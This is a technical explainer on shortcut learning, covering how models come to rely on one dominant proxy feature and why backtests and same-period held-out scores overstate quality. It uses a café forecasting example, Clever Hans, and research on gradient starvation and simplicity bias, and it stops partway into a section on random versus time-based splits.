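# Shortcut learning: reliance on one dominant feature, and why backtests overstate a model's quality

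## What is a shortcut, and what does a backtest measure?

Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns to predict an outcome from something that happened to accompany it in the data, rather than from what causes the outcome. The model scores well as long as the two occur together. This is a serious problem in forecasting because developers usually judge a model by testing it on past data, which tends to contain the same coincidence.

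In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting in Berlin a horse named Hans that seemed to add, read and tell the date by tapping out answers with a hoof. Hans also answered strangers when his owner was absent, and that September a group of thirteen men reported finding no tricks. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then ran a closer investigation, which his co-worker Oskar Pfungst described in the 1907 book *Clever Hans*. Pfungst alternated questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 8% of 49 trials when only he could see the card, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner had seen it too. In another test, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear for him to add. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right when neither man knew the total, and 29 of 31 when both did.

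Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Earlier trials with smaller or badly fitting covers had misled several observers into thinking that he needed no visual sign. Pfungst found the sign by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they involuntarily jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst could also produce this effect on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

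The earlier audiences had taken care to vary the questions and the questioner and to send the owner away. The horse still did well because the person asking always knew the answer. Only a trial in which the questioner did not know the answer could show whether the horse was doing arithmetic or reading the questioner's posture.

### Features, proxies and shortcuts

A *feature* is an input, or a pattern computed from the inputs, that a model can use to predict an outcome. A *proxy* is a feature that correlates with the outcome in the data at hand but does not produce it, like the jerk of the head. A *core feature* is one whose link to the outcome holds across the conditions in which people will use the model; for Hans it would have been the numbers themselves. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. The *dominant feature*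 is the single feature that determines most of a model's predictions. Dominance is a problem when that feature is a proxy, but a dominant feature can also be a core feature, and a proxy can have hardly any influence on the predictions.

Suppose a model forecasts whether lunch will be busy or quiet at a café beside an office block. The café's customers come from the offices, and the weekday is a proxy for how many people are there. A model that uses only the calendar may do well for years, but it fails in the month when the firms in the block let their staff work from home.

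Researchers had long studied the problem under separate names, such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) aimed to unify this work in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort decision rules by the data on which they work. Only some possible rules fit the training data. Of those, only some also work on new examples from the same source, and only the intended rule still works when the data differ systematically. A shortcut is a rule that works on new examples from the same source but fails on data that differ in this way. Their toy task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape separates the classes, but so does position, and so does a count of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the pictures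 indicates that shape is the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues add that once a model has found a predictive feature, its rule may come to depend entirely on that feature, and that this tendency is largely related to how easily training can extract each feature.

Defining a shortcut by the "intended" rule is awkward because, as they concede, the intended rule is in the eye of the beholder. A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), defines relevance by the task instead. If the task is to recognise waterbirds by their appearance, a model that uses the water in the background takes a shortcut, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the water is the relevant feature. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water) from those created by data collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a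 photographer's signature. This distinction helps a forecaster judge how long a proxy is likely to last. For decades, the day of the week predicted how full offices would be, whereas a signature of that kind is useless as soon as the model is applied outside its dataset. In the survey, a correlation with an irrelevant feature is spurious however strong it is. A forecaster has less reason to insist that a prediction rest on the right features, and a more practical criterion is whether the rule will fail when conditions change.

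Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, complain that the field still has no unified definition and offer one that a developer can compute. It uses pairs of examples on which two features disagree. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be features with two values each. Let $\Omega_\alpha$ be the set of pairs that differ in $\alpha$ and agree in $\beta$, and $\Omega_\beta$ the set of pairs that agree in $\alpha$ and differ in $\beta$. For each set $k$ they take the average

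$$S_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{same prediction}\} - \mathbf{1}\{\text{same true outcome}\}\right] \text{ over the pairs in } \Omega_k ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true of the pair and 0 otherwise. If $S_\alpha < S_\beta$, then $\alpha$ is a shortcut feature relative to $\beta$, and the shortcut bias is $(S_\beta - S_\alpha)/2$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

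In the café, let $\alpha$ be weekday or weekend and $\beta$ be offices full or empty. A Sunday and a public holiday that falls on a Wednesday differ in $\alpha$ and agree in $\beta$, and lunch is quiet on both. The calendar model predicts a busy Wednesday and a quiet Sunday, so the pair contributes 0 − 1 = −1. The holiday Wednesday and an ordinary Wednesday agree in $\alpha$ and differ in $\beta$. The model predicts a crowd on both, but the holiday was quiet, so the pair contributes 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is therefore 1, the maximum. A model that used office occupancy instead would score 0 on every pair and have a bias of 0. If the history had no days, such as these holidays, on which the two features disagreed, there would be no pairs to average.

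Li and colleagues define a core feature as one whose value two examples share if and only if they share the outcome, so the feature determines the outcome exactly. This definition suits digit recognition better than forecasting, where nothing measurable in advance determines the outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a condition that fits forecasting better. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the outcome that the core part lacks, and during deployment it carries none. If the café's model receives only a rough count of the people in the offices, the weekday improves the forecast while the old habits last, so a developer who includes it has made no obvious mistake.

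### What each score measures

*Training data* are the examples with known outcomes that developers use to fit a model. A score on these examples is weak evidence of the model's quality, because the model can memorise them. So developers keep some data out of training and score the model on these *held-out data*. They call the result a validation score if they use it to choose among models, and a test score if they use it only as a final check.

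Developers usually split the data at random, so the training and held-out examples come from the same distribution. For the café, this scatters the days of several years across both sets, so the model may train on a Tuesday and a Thursday and be tested on the Wednesday between them. A *split by time* uses everything up to some date for training and what follows for testing. A *backtest* replays past data as if the model had been forecasting at the time. At each past date, the developer gives the model only what somebody could have known that day, records the forecast, scores it against what happened next, and moves forward a step, often refitting the model along the way. *Live performance* is the score on events that had not happened when the developer finalized the model.

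| Score | Where the examples come from | What one can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | The data behind the fit | Whether the model reproduces what it has already seen |
| Held-out score, random split | The same period, shuffled | Whether the rule works on more examples of the same kind |
| Held-out score, split by time | A later stretch of the data | Whether a rule fitted up to a date went on working after it |
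| Backtest | A run of past dates, in order | How the whole procedure would have done in that stretch of history |
| Live performance | Events after the model was final | Whether the model works under present conditions |

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) introduces notation for the gap between held-out scores and performance in real use. The paper applies it to a collection of news articles, but it also works for forecasts. Let $R_{\text{dep}}(f)$ be the expected error rate of a rule $f$ on the cases in deployment, and $R_{\text{bench}}(f)$ its expected error rate on cases like those in the benchmark. A held-out score estimates $R_{\text{bench}}$. It is also a fair estimate of $R_{\text{dep}}$ only if the deployment and benchmark cases have about the same distribution.

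In a backtest, the benchmark is past data, but the model will be deployed on future data. The gap in performance between the two depends on *regimes*, periods during which the relations between features and outcome stay roughly the same. If every day in the café's records belongs to the regime in which weekdays fill the offices, even the most careful replay of those days measures performance only in that regime. Held-out data from the same period don't reveal the problem for the same reason. Live performance has a milder form of this weakness, since a good first year may only mean that the regime hasn't changed yet.

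Finance relies heavily on backtests, and some of its measures are also useful for other forecasts. The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above the risk-free rate (what an investor could earn without risk, for instance on short-term government debt) divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A strategy that earns an average of 8% a year when the risk-free rate is 3%, and whose returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, has a Sharpe ratio of (8 − 3)/10 = 0.5. A similar ratio for other forecasts is the average score per period divided by its standard deviation. In both cases, the standard deviation reflects only the variation that occurred in the sample. A proxy whose link to the outcome held steady throughout the backtest produces a high ratio, which does not include the loss that will follow when that link breaks.

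*Exposure*, in finance, is a portfolio's sensitivity to a common factor such as the stock market. A portfolio with a market exposure of 1.2 tends to gain 1.2% when the market gains 1%. *Alpha* is the part of the return that common factors do not explain. Suppose the market beats the risk-free rate by 10 percentage points in a year and this portfolio beats it by 12. The exposure accounts for all 12 points (1.2 × 10 = 12), so alpha is zero. The manager's good year came from a single dominant factor and is not evidence of skill. For predictive models in general, *feature exposure* is the correlation between a model's predictions and one feature. The café's calendar model, which predicts a crowd on every weekday and on no other day, has an exposure of 1 to the weekday feature.

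### Overfitting, leakage and shortcuts

A score can be too high for several reasons, which writers often confuse. One is *overfitting*, which means fitting noise. The café's model might learn that the 17th was busy three months in a row and predict a crowd on the next 17th. The pattern was a coincidence in the sample, so it does not recur in the held-out days, and a properly computed held-out score reveals the error.

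*Leakage* is a separate problem, which *Leakage in data mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, defines as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available. For example, the number of bread rolls left at closing time is an excellent guide to how busy lunch was, but the owner needs the forecast at eleven in the morning, before that number exists. The held-out days include that column too, so the held-out score rises along with the training score, and the owner discovers the fault on the first day of real use. Leakage from the future into a backtest is called *look-ahead*. Leakage can be hard to spot. UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, a teaching page, warns against filling in missing values or rescaling with averages from the full dataset, because these averages carry information about the test data into training.

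A shortcut relies on a real correlation rather than noise, and on information that is legitimately available when the prediction is made, such as the weekday. The model scores well on held-out data and in live use until conditions change, and then it fails even though everyone followed correct procedure. The timing of a failure is therefore a fair guide to its cause. Overfitting usually shows up on held-out data, leakage when the model is first used live, and a shortcut when conditions change.

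This guide can fail because the faults can occur together. If X-rays of the same patient are in both the training and test sets, a case that UCSB Library also describes, a model can memorise individual patients' anatomy. This is overfitting, but it can raise the held-out score because of the leak between the sets. A model can also overfit while relying on a shortcut. Suppose the café's model sets a separate level for each day of the week in each month, which makes 84 levels from two years of data, with eight or nine days for each. Weekdays really are busier than weekends, if only temporarily, but any tendency for Tuesdays in March to be busier than Tuesdays in April is probably noise. Testing on held-out data will expose the noise, but the weekday rule will still look sound.

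Leakage and shortcuts can be hard to distinguish even in principle. Perlich, Melville and colleagues report in *Breast Cancer Identification* that predictive information in the patient identifier was among the most important components of their winning entry to a 2008 contest on the early detection of breast cancer. A patient identifier does not cause cancer, so the link presumably came from how somebody had assembled or numbered the records. The identifier looks like an ordinary proxy, since a new patient would also have one, but it looks like leakage too, because it carried information about the diagnosis that a clinic should not expect to have.

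The news articles that Verma examined contain both faults. The dataset has 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the others. Under an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test documents also appear word for word in the training set. Verma calls both faults leakage, while *Fairness is Not Flat* (2026) counts direct data leakage as a kind of spurious correlation.

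The choice between the words "leak" and "shortcut" matters because the two problems need different fixes. Deleting the duplicates before the split permanently fixes the leak they cause. The agency's name is a different problem because a model can read it as easily in a new article as in an old one. The name stops indicating whether an article is true only when honest reports come from another source or a forger adds a Reuters dateline. No split of this collection would put more than a handful of such articles in the test set.

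## Why does training settle on one feature when others also predict the outcome?

Most datasets contain several features that predict the outcome. A model could combine them, but training often produces a model that relies on only one, partly because a model learns some features much faster than others. This difference in speed occurs even in ordinary linear regression.

### How fast training learns each feature

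*Gradient descent* fits a model by repeated small corrections. At each step it changes every coefficient in proportion to how steeply the training error falls as that coefficient changes. Suppose a linear model predicts the outcome as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, where the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Feature $j$ has variance $v_j$, and its best coefficient is $w_j^*$. If the loss is half the average squared error, its slope with respect to $w_j$ is $v_j(w_j - w_j^*)$. A step of size $\eta$ therefore multiplies the error in the coefficient, $w_j - w_j^*$, by $1 - \eta v_j$. After $t$ steps the fraction left is

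$$(1 - \eta v_j)^t .$$

After $t = 20$ steps with $\eta = 0.05$, a feature of variance 10 has $0.5^{20}$, or about 0.000001, of its initial error left, while a feature of variance 0.1 has $0.995^{20}$, or about 0.90. Increasing $\eta$ helps little because it has to stay below 0.2. Above that, $\eta v$ exceeds 2 for the feature of variance 10, and the error along that feature grows. Even with $\eta = 0.2$, the feature of variance 0.1 would have about 0.67 of its error left after 20 steps.

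The formula contains only the feature's variance, which depends on the units, and not the strength of the feature's link to the outcome. If the café records the number of people in the offices in hundreds, a standard deviation of 32 people gives a variance of about 0.1. If it records the same number in tens, the variance is about 10. The owner can therefore turn a slow feature into a fast one by changing the units, without adding any information.

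Developers often rescale all features to the same variance, but this does not remove the correlations between them. Suppose the weekday and the headcount each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The formula then applies to their sum and difference (each divided by $\sqrt{2}$), which are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. With $\eta = 0.5$, 20 steps remove almost all the error along the sum, but 36% remains along the difference. The model has learned that crowds come when both features are high, but not yet which feature matters when they differ, as on a public holiday. *Whitening*, which removes the correlations and gives every feature the same variance, would make the error shrink at the same speed in every direction.

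In linear regression, these effects only delay learning. With enough steps, the model reaches the same predictions whatever units the features are measured in, and learning one of two uncorrelated features does not slow learning of the other. But developers often stop training once the validation score stops improving, which can make the delay permanent. If the proxy also works on the held-out days, the score may level off before the model has learned much from cases where the features disagree.

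### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, with which learning one feature can hold back the learning of another even when the two are uncorrelated. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analysed how this happens. Let the two possible outcomes be $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let $f$ be the model's output, whose sign is the prediction. The margin $m = yf$ is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. The logistic loss, or cross-entropy for two classes, is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. The size of its slope with respect to the output is

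$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}} ,$$

which is 0.5 at margin 0, about 0.12 at margin 2 and about 0.018 at margin 4.

In a linear classifier trained with logistic loss, each step changes the coefficient of feature $j$ by the learning rate $\eta$ times the average of $y x_j/(1 + e^m)$ over the examples, where $m$ is an example's margin. For a given example, the factor $1/(1+e^m)$ is the same for every feature. Once one feature has brought an example to a margin of 4, that example contributes less than 4% of what it did at the start to the learning of any other feature, however informative.

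Suppose a proxy always equals $3y$ in the training data and a core feature always equals $y$, so either one alone could classify every example correctly. If both coefficients start at zero, the proxy's coefficient grows three times as fast, and each unit of that coefficient changes the output three times as much. The proxy therefore contributes nine times as much to the output. At a margin of 4, the proxy contributes 3.6 and the core feature 0.4, whereas two features of equal size would contribute 2 each. Further training keeps the ratio at nine to one while the margin grows more and more slowly. If the proxy's sign reverses in deployment, the margin becomes −3.6 + 0.4 = −3.2, and the model is confidently wrong.

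The formal definition follows the same idea. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, as the network represents them, and let $z_j^*$ be the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0 ,$$

that is, if strengthening $i$ weakens the response to $j$. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that when training couples two features of unequal strength, the stronger one starves the weaker. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output stays close to a linear function of its parameters.

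They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and produced a curved boundary. After a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. The curved boundary did not return with longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (randomly switching off units during training), batch normalisation, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

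Starvation can also be useful if the dominant feature still works on the test data, because a network that never learns the weaker features has fewer opportunities to overfit. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network that learns to read the arrows makes no errors on the book, so further training on it teaches the network nothing, even though every game also contains information about how to play. They want the network to learn chess as well as the arrows. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs so that training can continue on the other features.

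### Networks that use only the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme case. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules, which researchers had mostly praised because simple rules tend to overfit less. The paper's MNIST-CIFAR dataset combines images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of vehicles and animals). Each picture joins a digit and a vehicle, one above the other. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck. Either half of the picture is enough to tell the classes apart, but the rule for telling the digits apart is much simpler.

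Shah and colleagues trained networks of four architectures on 50,000 such pictures, and all four reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks used, they randomised one half at a time, which broke its link to the class but left it looking normal. With random digits, the networks' outputs no longer distinguished the classes. With random vehicles, the outputs hardly changed, so the networks' confidence hardly fell even though the two halves now often indicated different classes. The vehicles were learnable too, since one of the architectures, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

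Networks read the digits more accurately than the vehicles, but a simple feature can dominate even without that advantage. Shah and colleagues showed this with artificial data, measuring a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that makes the best use of it. One feature needed only a single cut-off point but could classify at most 95% of cases correctly, while each of the others needed six pieces and could classify every case. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored 94% to 95% on test data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers randomised the simple feature. When the researchers removed that feature before training, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Simplicity bias had therefore reduced accuracy by about five percentage points without any change in conditions. With the simple feature present, training accuracy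 was between 98% and 100%, so the networks must have fitted many of the cases that the feature misclassifies in a way that did not carry over to new data.

The usual remedies of L2 regularisation (the same penalty as weight decay), dropout and *adversarial training* left the complex features unused. In adversarial training, developers train on examples altered slightly to provoke errors. Ensembles, which average several independently trained networks, also failed, because averaging cannot add a feature that none of the networks uses. One simple feature still determined the predictions even alongside 249 complex ones. Shah and colleagues also prove, for a network with one hidden layer and a particular artificial dataset, that training puts nearly all the useful weight on the linear feature and hardly moves the weight on an equally predictive feature that needs a bent boundary.

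Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to MNIST-CIFAR and trained networks that do use the vehicle half of each image, without specifying in advance which half was the shortcut. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and a singular value decomposition ranks the directions in that input by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Yunis trained a four-layer network, recorded the top three directions of each matrix, and then retrained from scratch while removing those directions from every update. Each further round blocked three more directions per matrix.

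To test the networks, Yunis swapped the digits between the two classes and kept the labels the same. Networks from the early rounds then misclassified nearly 100% of the pictures. The swap made little difference to networks from the late rounds, but they misclassified more than 70% when the vehicles were swapped instead. By then the blocking had destroyed most of the signal from the digits, so the late networks had largely switched from relying on the digits to relying on the vehicles. The effect on accuracy is unclear, because validation error rose over the rounds according to the text of the thesis but fell according to a figure caption.

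Two variants of the method did not work on MNIST-CIFAR. One treated all the weights as a single long list instead of as matrices. The other used Muon, an optimiser that gives relatively more emphasis to less prominent directions. The version that worked on MNIST-CIFAR brought no clear benefit in larger image networks. When Yunis tested the learned features on a related task, ensembles from successive rounds scored 30.4%, against 29.8% for ensembles of ordinary networks. Yunis suspects that the larger networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form that the blocked directions did not cover.

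### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the outcome, and its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Pezeshki and colleagues' measure of strength does not distinguish between the two.

Hermann and colleagues generated a core value and a shortcut value for each example, both correlated with the class. They multiplied each value by a chosen factor, spread it over 100 input numbers along its own random direction, and added the two results. A larger factor makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity. They fixed the core feature's predictivity at 90%, meaning that it indicated the class correctly 90% of the time. They varied the shortcut feature's predictivity up to 90% and made the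 shortcut more available than the core feature, by ratios that reached 64 or more.

Even a statistically optimal classifier would use the shortcut feature to some extent, because it adds information. To account for this, the *shortcut bias* is calculated in two steps. The first takes how closely a network's decisions follow the shortcut feature and subtracts how closely they follow the other feature. The second subtracts the same difference for the optimal classifier. The shortcut bias is above zero when a network uses the shortcut feature more than its predictivity justifies.

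When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut feature was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive, as in one case with a predictivity of 85% and an availability ratio of 64. Deeper networks and networks with nonlinear units had a larger bias, while linear networks came close to the optimum. In a version with pictures, a coloured circle represented the shortcut feature and a coloured square the core feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the circle when it was larger than the square, even when the circle's colour was less predictive.

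For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for the trade-off. Let $a_i$ be the availability of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ its average distance from the dividing line between the classes, in standard deviations, so that a larger $\mu_i$ means higher predictivity. A network of rectified linear units (ReLU, which output zero for negative inputs) is more sensitive to feature 1 when

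$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2 .$$

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$ and one of 85% to $\mu = 1.04$. Under this rule, the less predictive feature becomes the more influential one once it is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The rule gives the direction of the preference but not its size. Its derivation approximates the kernel and assumes little variation within each class. In a linear network, the corresponding difference is always zero.

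Results were similar for photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds, keeping the bird 99% predictive of the class and varying how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures whose background contradicted the bird fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on those pictures. This links the effect to availability, because the bird's predictivity had not changed.

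Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found that simplicity bias can reduce accuracy on real data even when the training and test images come from the same source. They studied images in which fine texture carries the information, such as tissue samples, textiles and ground surfaces. Any image is a sum of patterns, from slow changes in brightness across the picture (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Networks based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components, which include shading and camera effects. When the researchers deleted those components from both the training and the test images, accuracy rose by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, where the shape of the object matters more, the gain was only 0.6%. The researchers chose the number of deleted components that gave the highest validation accuracy, which probably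 overstates the gains slightly.

### Newer theories

A recent explanation generalises the learning-speed formula with the *neural tangent kernel*. For each pair of examples, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In very wide networks, it stays nearly constant during training. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training examples, and under squared error the network learns each pattern independently. An *eigenfunction* extends such a pattern to new inputs. Each pattern has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, and after training time $t$, the fraction of the error left along that pattern is $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. This is the continuous form of $(1 - \eta v)^t$, with the eigenvalue in place of the variance.

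Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use this kernel to study data in which most examples share a proxy, such as pictures of waterbirds on water. They assume a linear network and examples that form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters. Suppose the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to each other as seen from the origin. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of examples in cluster $k$, $d_k$ the distance of its centre from the origin, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. The eigenvalue for cluster $k$ and the size of its weight in the finished network are

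$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2 + \pi_k d_k^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k d_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k d_k^2} .$$

Suppose one cluster has 90% of the examples and another has 10%, with $d_k = 1$ for both and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. The eigenvalues are 1.0 and 0.2, so the network learns the large cluster's feature five times as fast. The final weights are 0.9 and 0.5. If the examples in each cluster were identical, $\sigma^2$ would be zero and both weights would be 1. The imbalance in the final weights therefore depends on the scatter within the clusters, and further training does not remove it.

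Lim and colleagues conclude that starvation by wide margins cannot be the only major cause of shortcuts, since the imbalance arises under squared error and can persist when a penalty such as spectral decoupling controls the margin. This does not necessarily contradict Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks have no availability bias, because that proof concerns the scale of the features and assumes that the scatter is small. Lim and colleagues instead vary the number of examples in each cluster, and they regard the assumption of small scatter as risky for real data. They also found that, in nonlinear networks trained on the bird pictures, the features with the largest eigenvalues focused on the background.

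Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice of feature by the amount of data. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training outcomes, which consists of a description of the rule and then of whatever the rule leaves unexplained. For $N$ examples the cost of a rule $p$, apart from a part that is the same for all rules, is

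$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p) ,$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule in bits and $D(p)$ is the average number of bits per example that it wastes compared with the best possible prediction.

Suppose the café's owner pools records from several branches. The calendar rule takes 20 bits and wastes 0.10 bits a day, while a rule based on office occupancy takes 60 bits and wastes 0.02 a day. The calendar rule gives the shorter description for fewer than 500 days of records, and the occupancy rule does for more. A third rule uses small peculiarities in the records to identify each branch, then applies that branch's habits. It takes 260 bits and wastes none, so it gives the shortest description beyond 10,000 days, but it may fail at a new branch. More data therefore first favours occupancy over the simple shortcut, and later favours a complicated shortcut over occupancy. Marty and colleagues tested the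 idea on coloured digits with watermarks, where colour was the simple shortcut and the watermarks were the complicated cues. They report that networks moved between features in the order the theory predicts.

The theory assumes that training finds something close to the shortest description. Shah and colleagues' experiments on artificial data cast doubt on this. Their networks kept relying on a simple feature that was 95% accurate, even though they had enough examples to learn the perfect features when the simple one was absent. With that amount of data, a longer rule might still have added more to the description than it saved, but the result is also consistent with the simple feature having prevented training from finding a better rule.

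Making the shortcut less reliable in the training data can do harm instead of helping. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports one such case. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were trained to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, which gave the right answer in a chosen share of the training examples. A run counted as a success if the network at any point scored 100% on a test set where the shortcut was always wrong. The table gives the share of successes among 30 runs.

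| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | Shortcut right in 70% | Shortcut right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut has to *saturate*, meaning that the network classifies the many examples that fit it with such wide margins that their gradients almost vanish, as in gradient starvation. The exceptions still have large gradients, which can push a network with enough capacity towards the general rule. In the two-layer, two-head networks trained with a 90% shortcut, the gradient from the exceptions was about 17 times as large as that from the other examples at the end of training.

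This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gradients from the two groups must roughly cancel whenever training settles. With nine ordinary examples for each exception, the average exception's gradient must therefore be about nine times as large. In the one-layer, one-head networks, the ratios for the three columns of the table were 1.0, 2.4 and 8.8, almost exactly the 1, 2.3 and 9 needed for the gradients to cancel. Yet these networks kept using the shortcut when it was right 90% of the time. Large gradients from the exceptions are therefore not enough to move a network off the shortcut, and Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational. The failures in the 50% column are also not shortcuts, because there the largest number carries no information about the answer. The finding may be specific to tasks in which the core feature is very hard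 to learn. It is also fragile. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached 100% at the 90% setting, but 15 of them later fell back.

### When more training or more data helps

The accounts agree that a feature can dominate for reasons unrelated to whether it causes the outcome, but they differ on what makes a feature easy to learn. Shah and colleagues measure this by the number of pieces in the decision boundary the feature requires, while Marty and colleagues measure it in bits. In Hermann and colleagues' main experiments, a straight boundary was enough for both features, so the number of pieces could not explain why networks relied more on the amplified one. Forecasters should therefore watch for proxies that are large in scale or repeated across many inputs, as well as simple ones.

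They also differ on how long the dominance lasts. Longer training removes it in linear regression if the features are not perfectly redundant, but did not remove it in Pezeshki and colleagues' example. In Lim and colleagues' model, the imbalance is part of the best solution the network can reach. More data helps in Marty and colleagues' theory, but only if the core feature predicts the training outcomes better than the proxy does. Suppose the café's records contain no holidays or other days when the weekday fails to predict office occupancy. The calendar rule and the occupancy rule then waste the same number of bits per day, so the calendar rule remains the shorter description however many years of such days the owner adds.

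## Why does held-out data from the same period miss the problem?

More varied records do not necessarily solve the problem. Even if the proxy and the core features disagree on many days, and training finds the rule with the highest expected score on held-out data from the same period, that rule can still depend heavily on the proxy.

### A worked example

Suppose a model forecasts whether a shop's daily sales will be above or below their median, so that both outcomes are equally likely. Each of its four inputs points to one outcome. A proxy is right on 90% of days, and three core features are each right on 70% of days. Given the outcome, the inputs are independent, so an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.

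The best rule follows the proxy unless all three core features disagree with it. This rule weighs each input by its odds of being right, which are 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 1 for the proxy and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 to 1 for each core feature. The odds of independent inputs multiply, so if all three core features disagree with the proxy, their combined odds are 2.33³, or 12.7 to 1, which is higher than the proxy's 9 to 1. If only two disagree, the third cancels one of them, and the remaining 2.33 to 1 is too low to override the proxy.

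Let $q$ be the share of days on which the proxy is right. On those days the rule fails only if all three core features are wrong, which has a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027. On the other days it succeeds only if all three are right, which has a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343. Its accuracy is

$$0.973\,q + 0.343\,(1-q) = 0.343 + 0.63\,q .$$

With $q = 0.9$ this gives 91.0%. A majority vote of the core features is right when all three or exactly two of them are right, so its accuracy is 0.343 + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% and does not depend on the proxy.

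| Proxy right on | Best rule for the backtest period | Majority of the core features | Proxy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of days | 91.0% | 78.4% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 84.7% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 65.8% | 78.4% | 50.0% |

The best rule and the majority vote are equally accurate when 0.343 + 0.63$q$ = 0.784, which gives $q$ = 0.7. They make different forecasts only when exactly two core features disagree with the proxy. Two inputs then support each forecast, and if the proxy is exactly as reliable as a core feature, each forecast is right half the time.

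While the proxy is right on 90% of days, no rule based on these four inputs has an expected accuracy above 91.0%, so held-out data from that period can make the rule look faulty only by chance. A larger test does not help. On 1,000 held-out days, the rule's expected lead over the majority vote is 12.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4. On 10,000 days, the standard error falls to about 0.4, so the developer becomes more certain of a lead that will turn into a deficit of the same size if the proxy's accuracy falls to 50%. This happens even if the backtest has no leakage and the developer tries only one model, so that the result is not also inflated by choosing among many.

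### Random splits and splits by time

A random split gives the training and test sets nearly the same correlations. If the proxy is right on 900 of 1,000 days and the developer draws 200 days at random for testing, the proxy will be right on about 90% of the test days, with a standard error of about two points. The draw is very unlikely to produce a test set in which the proxy is right on only 70% of days, since that would be about ten standard errors lower.

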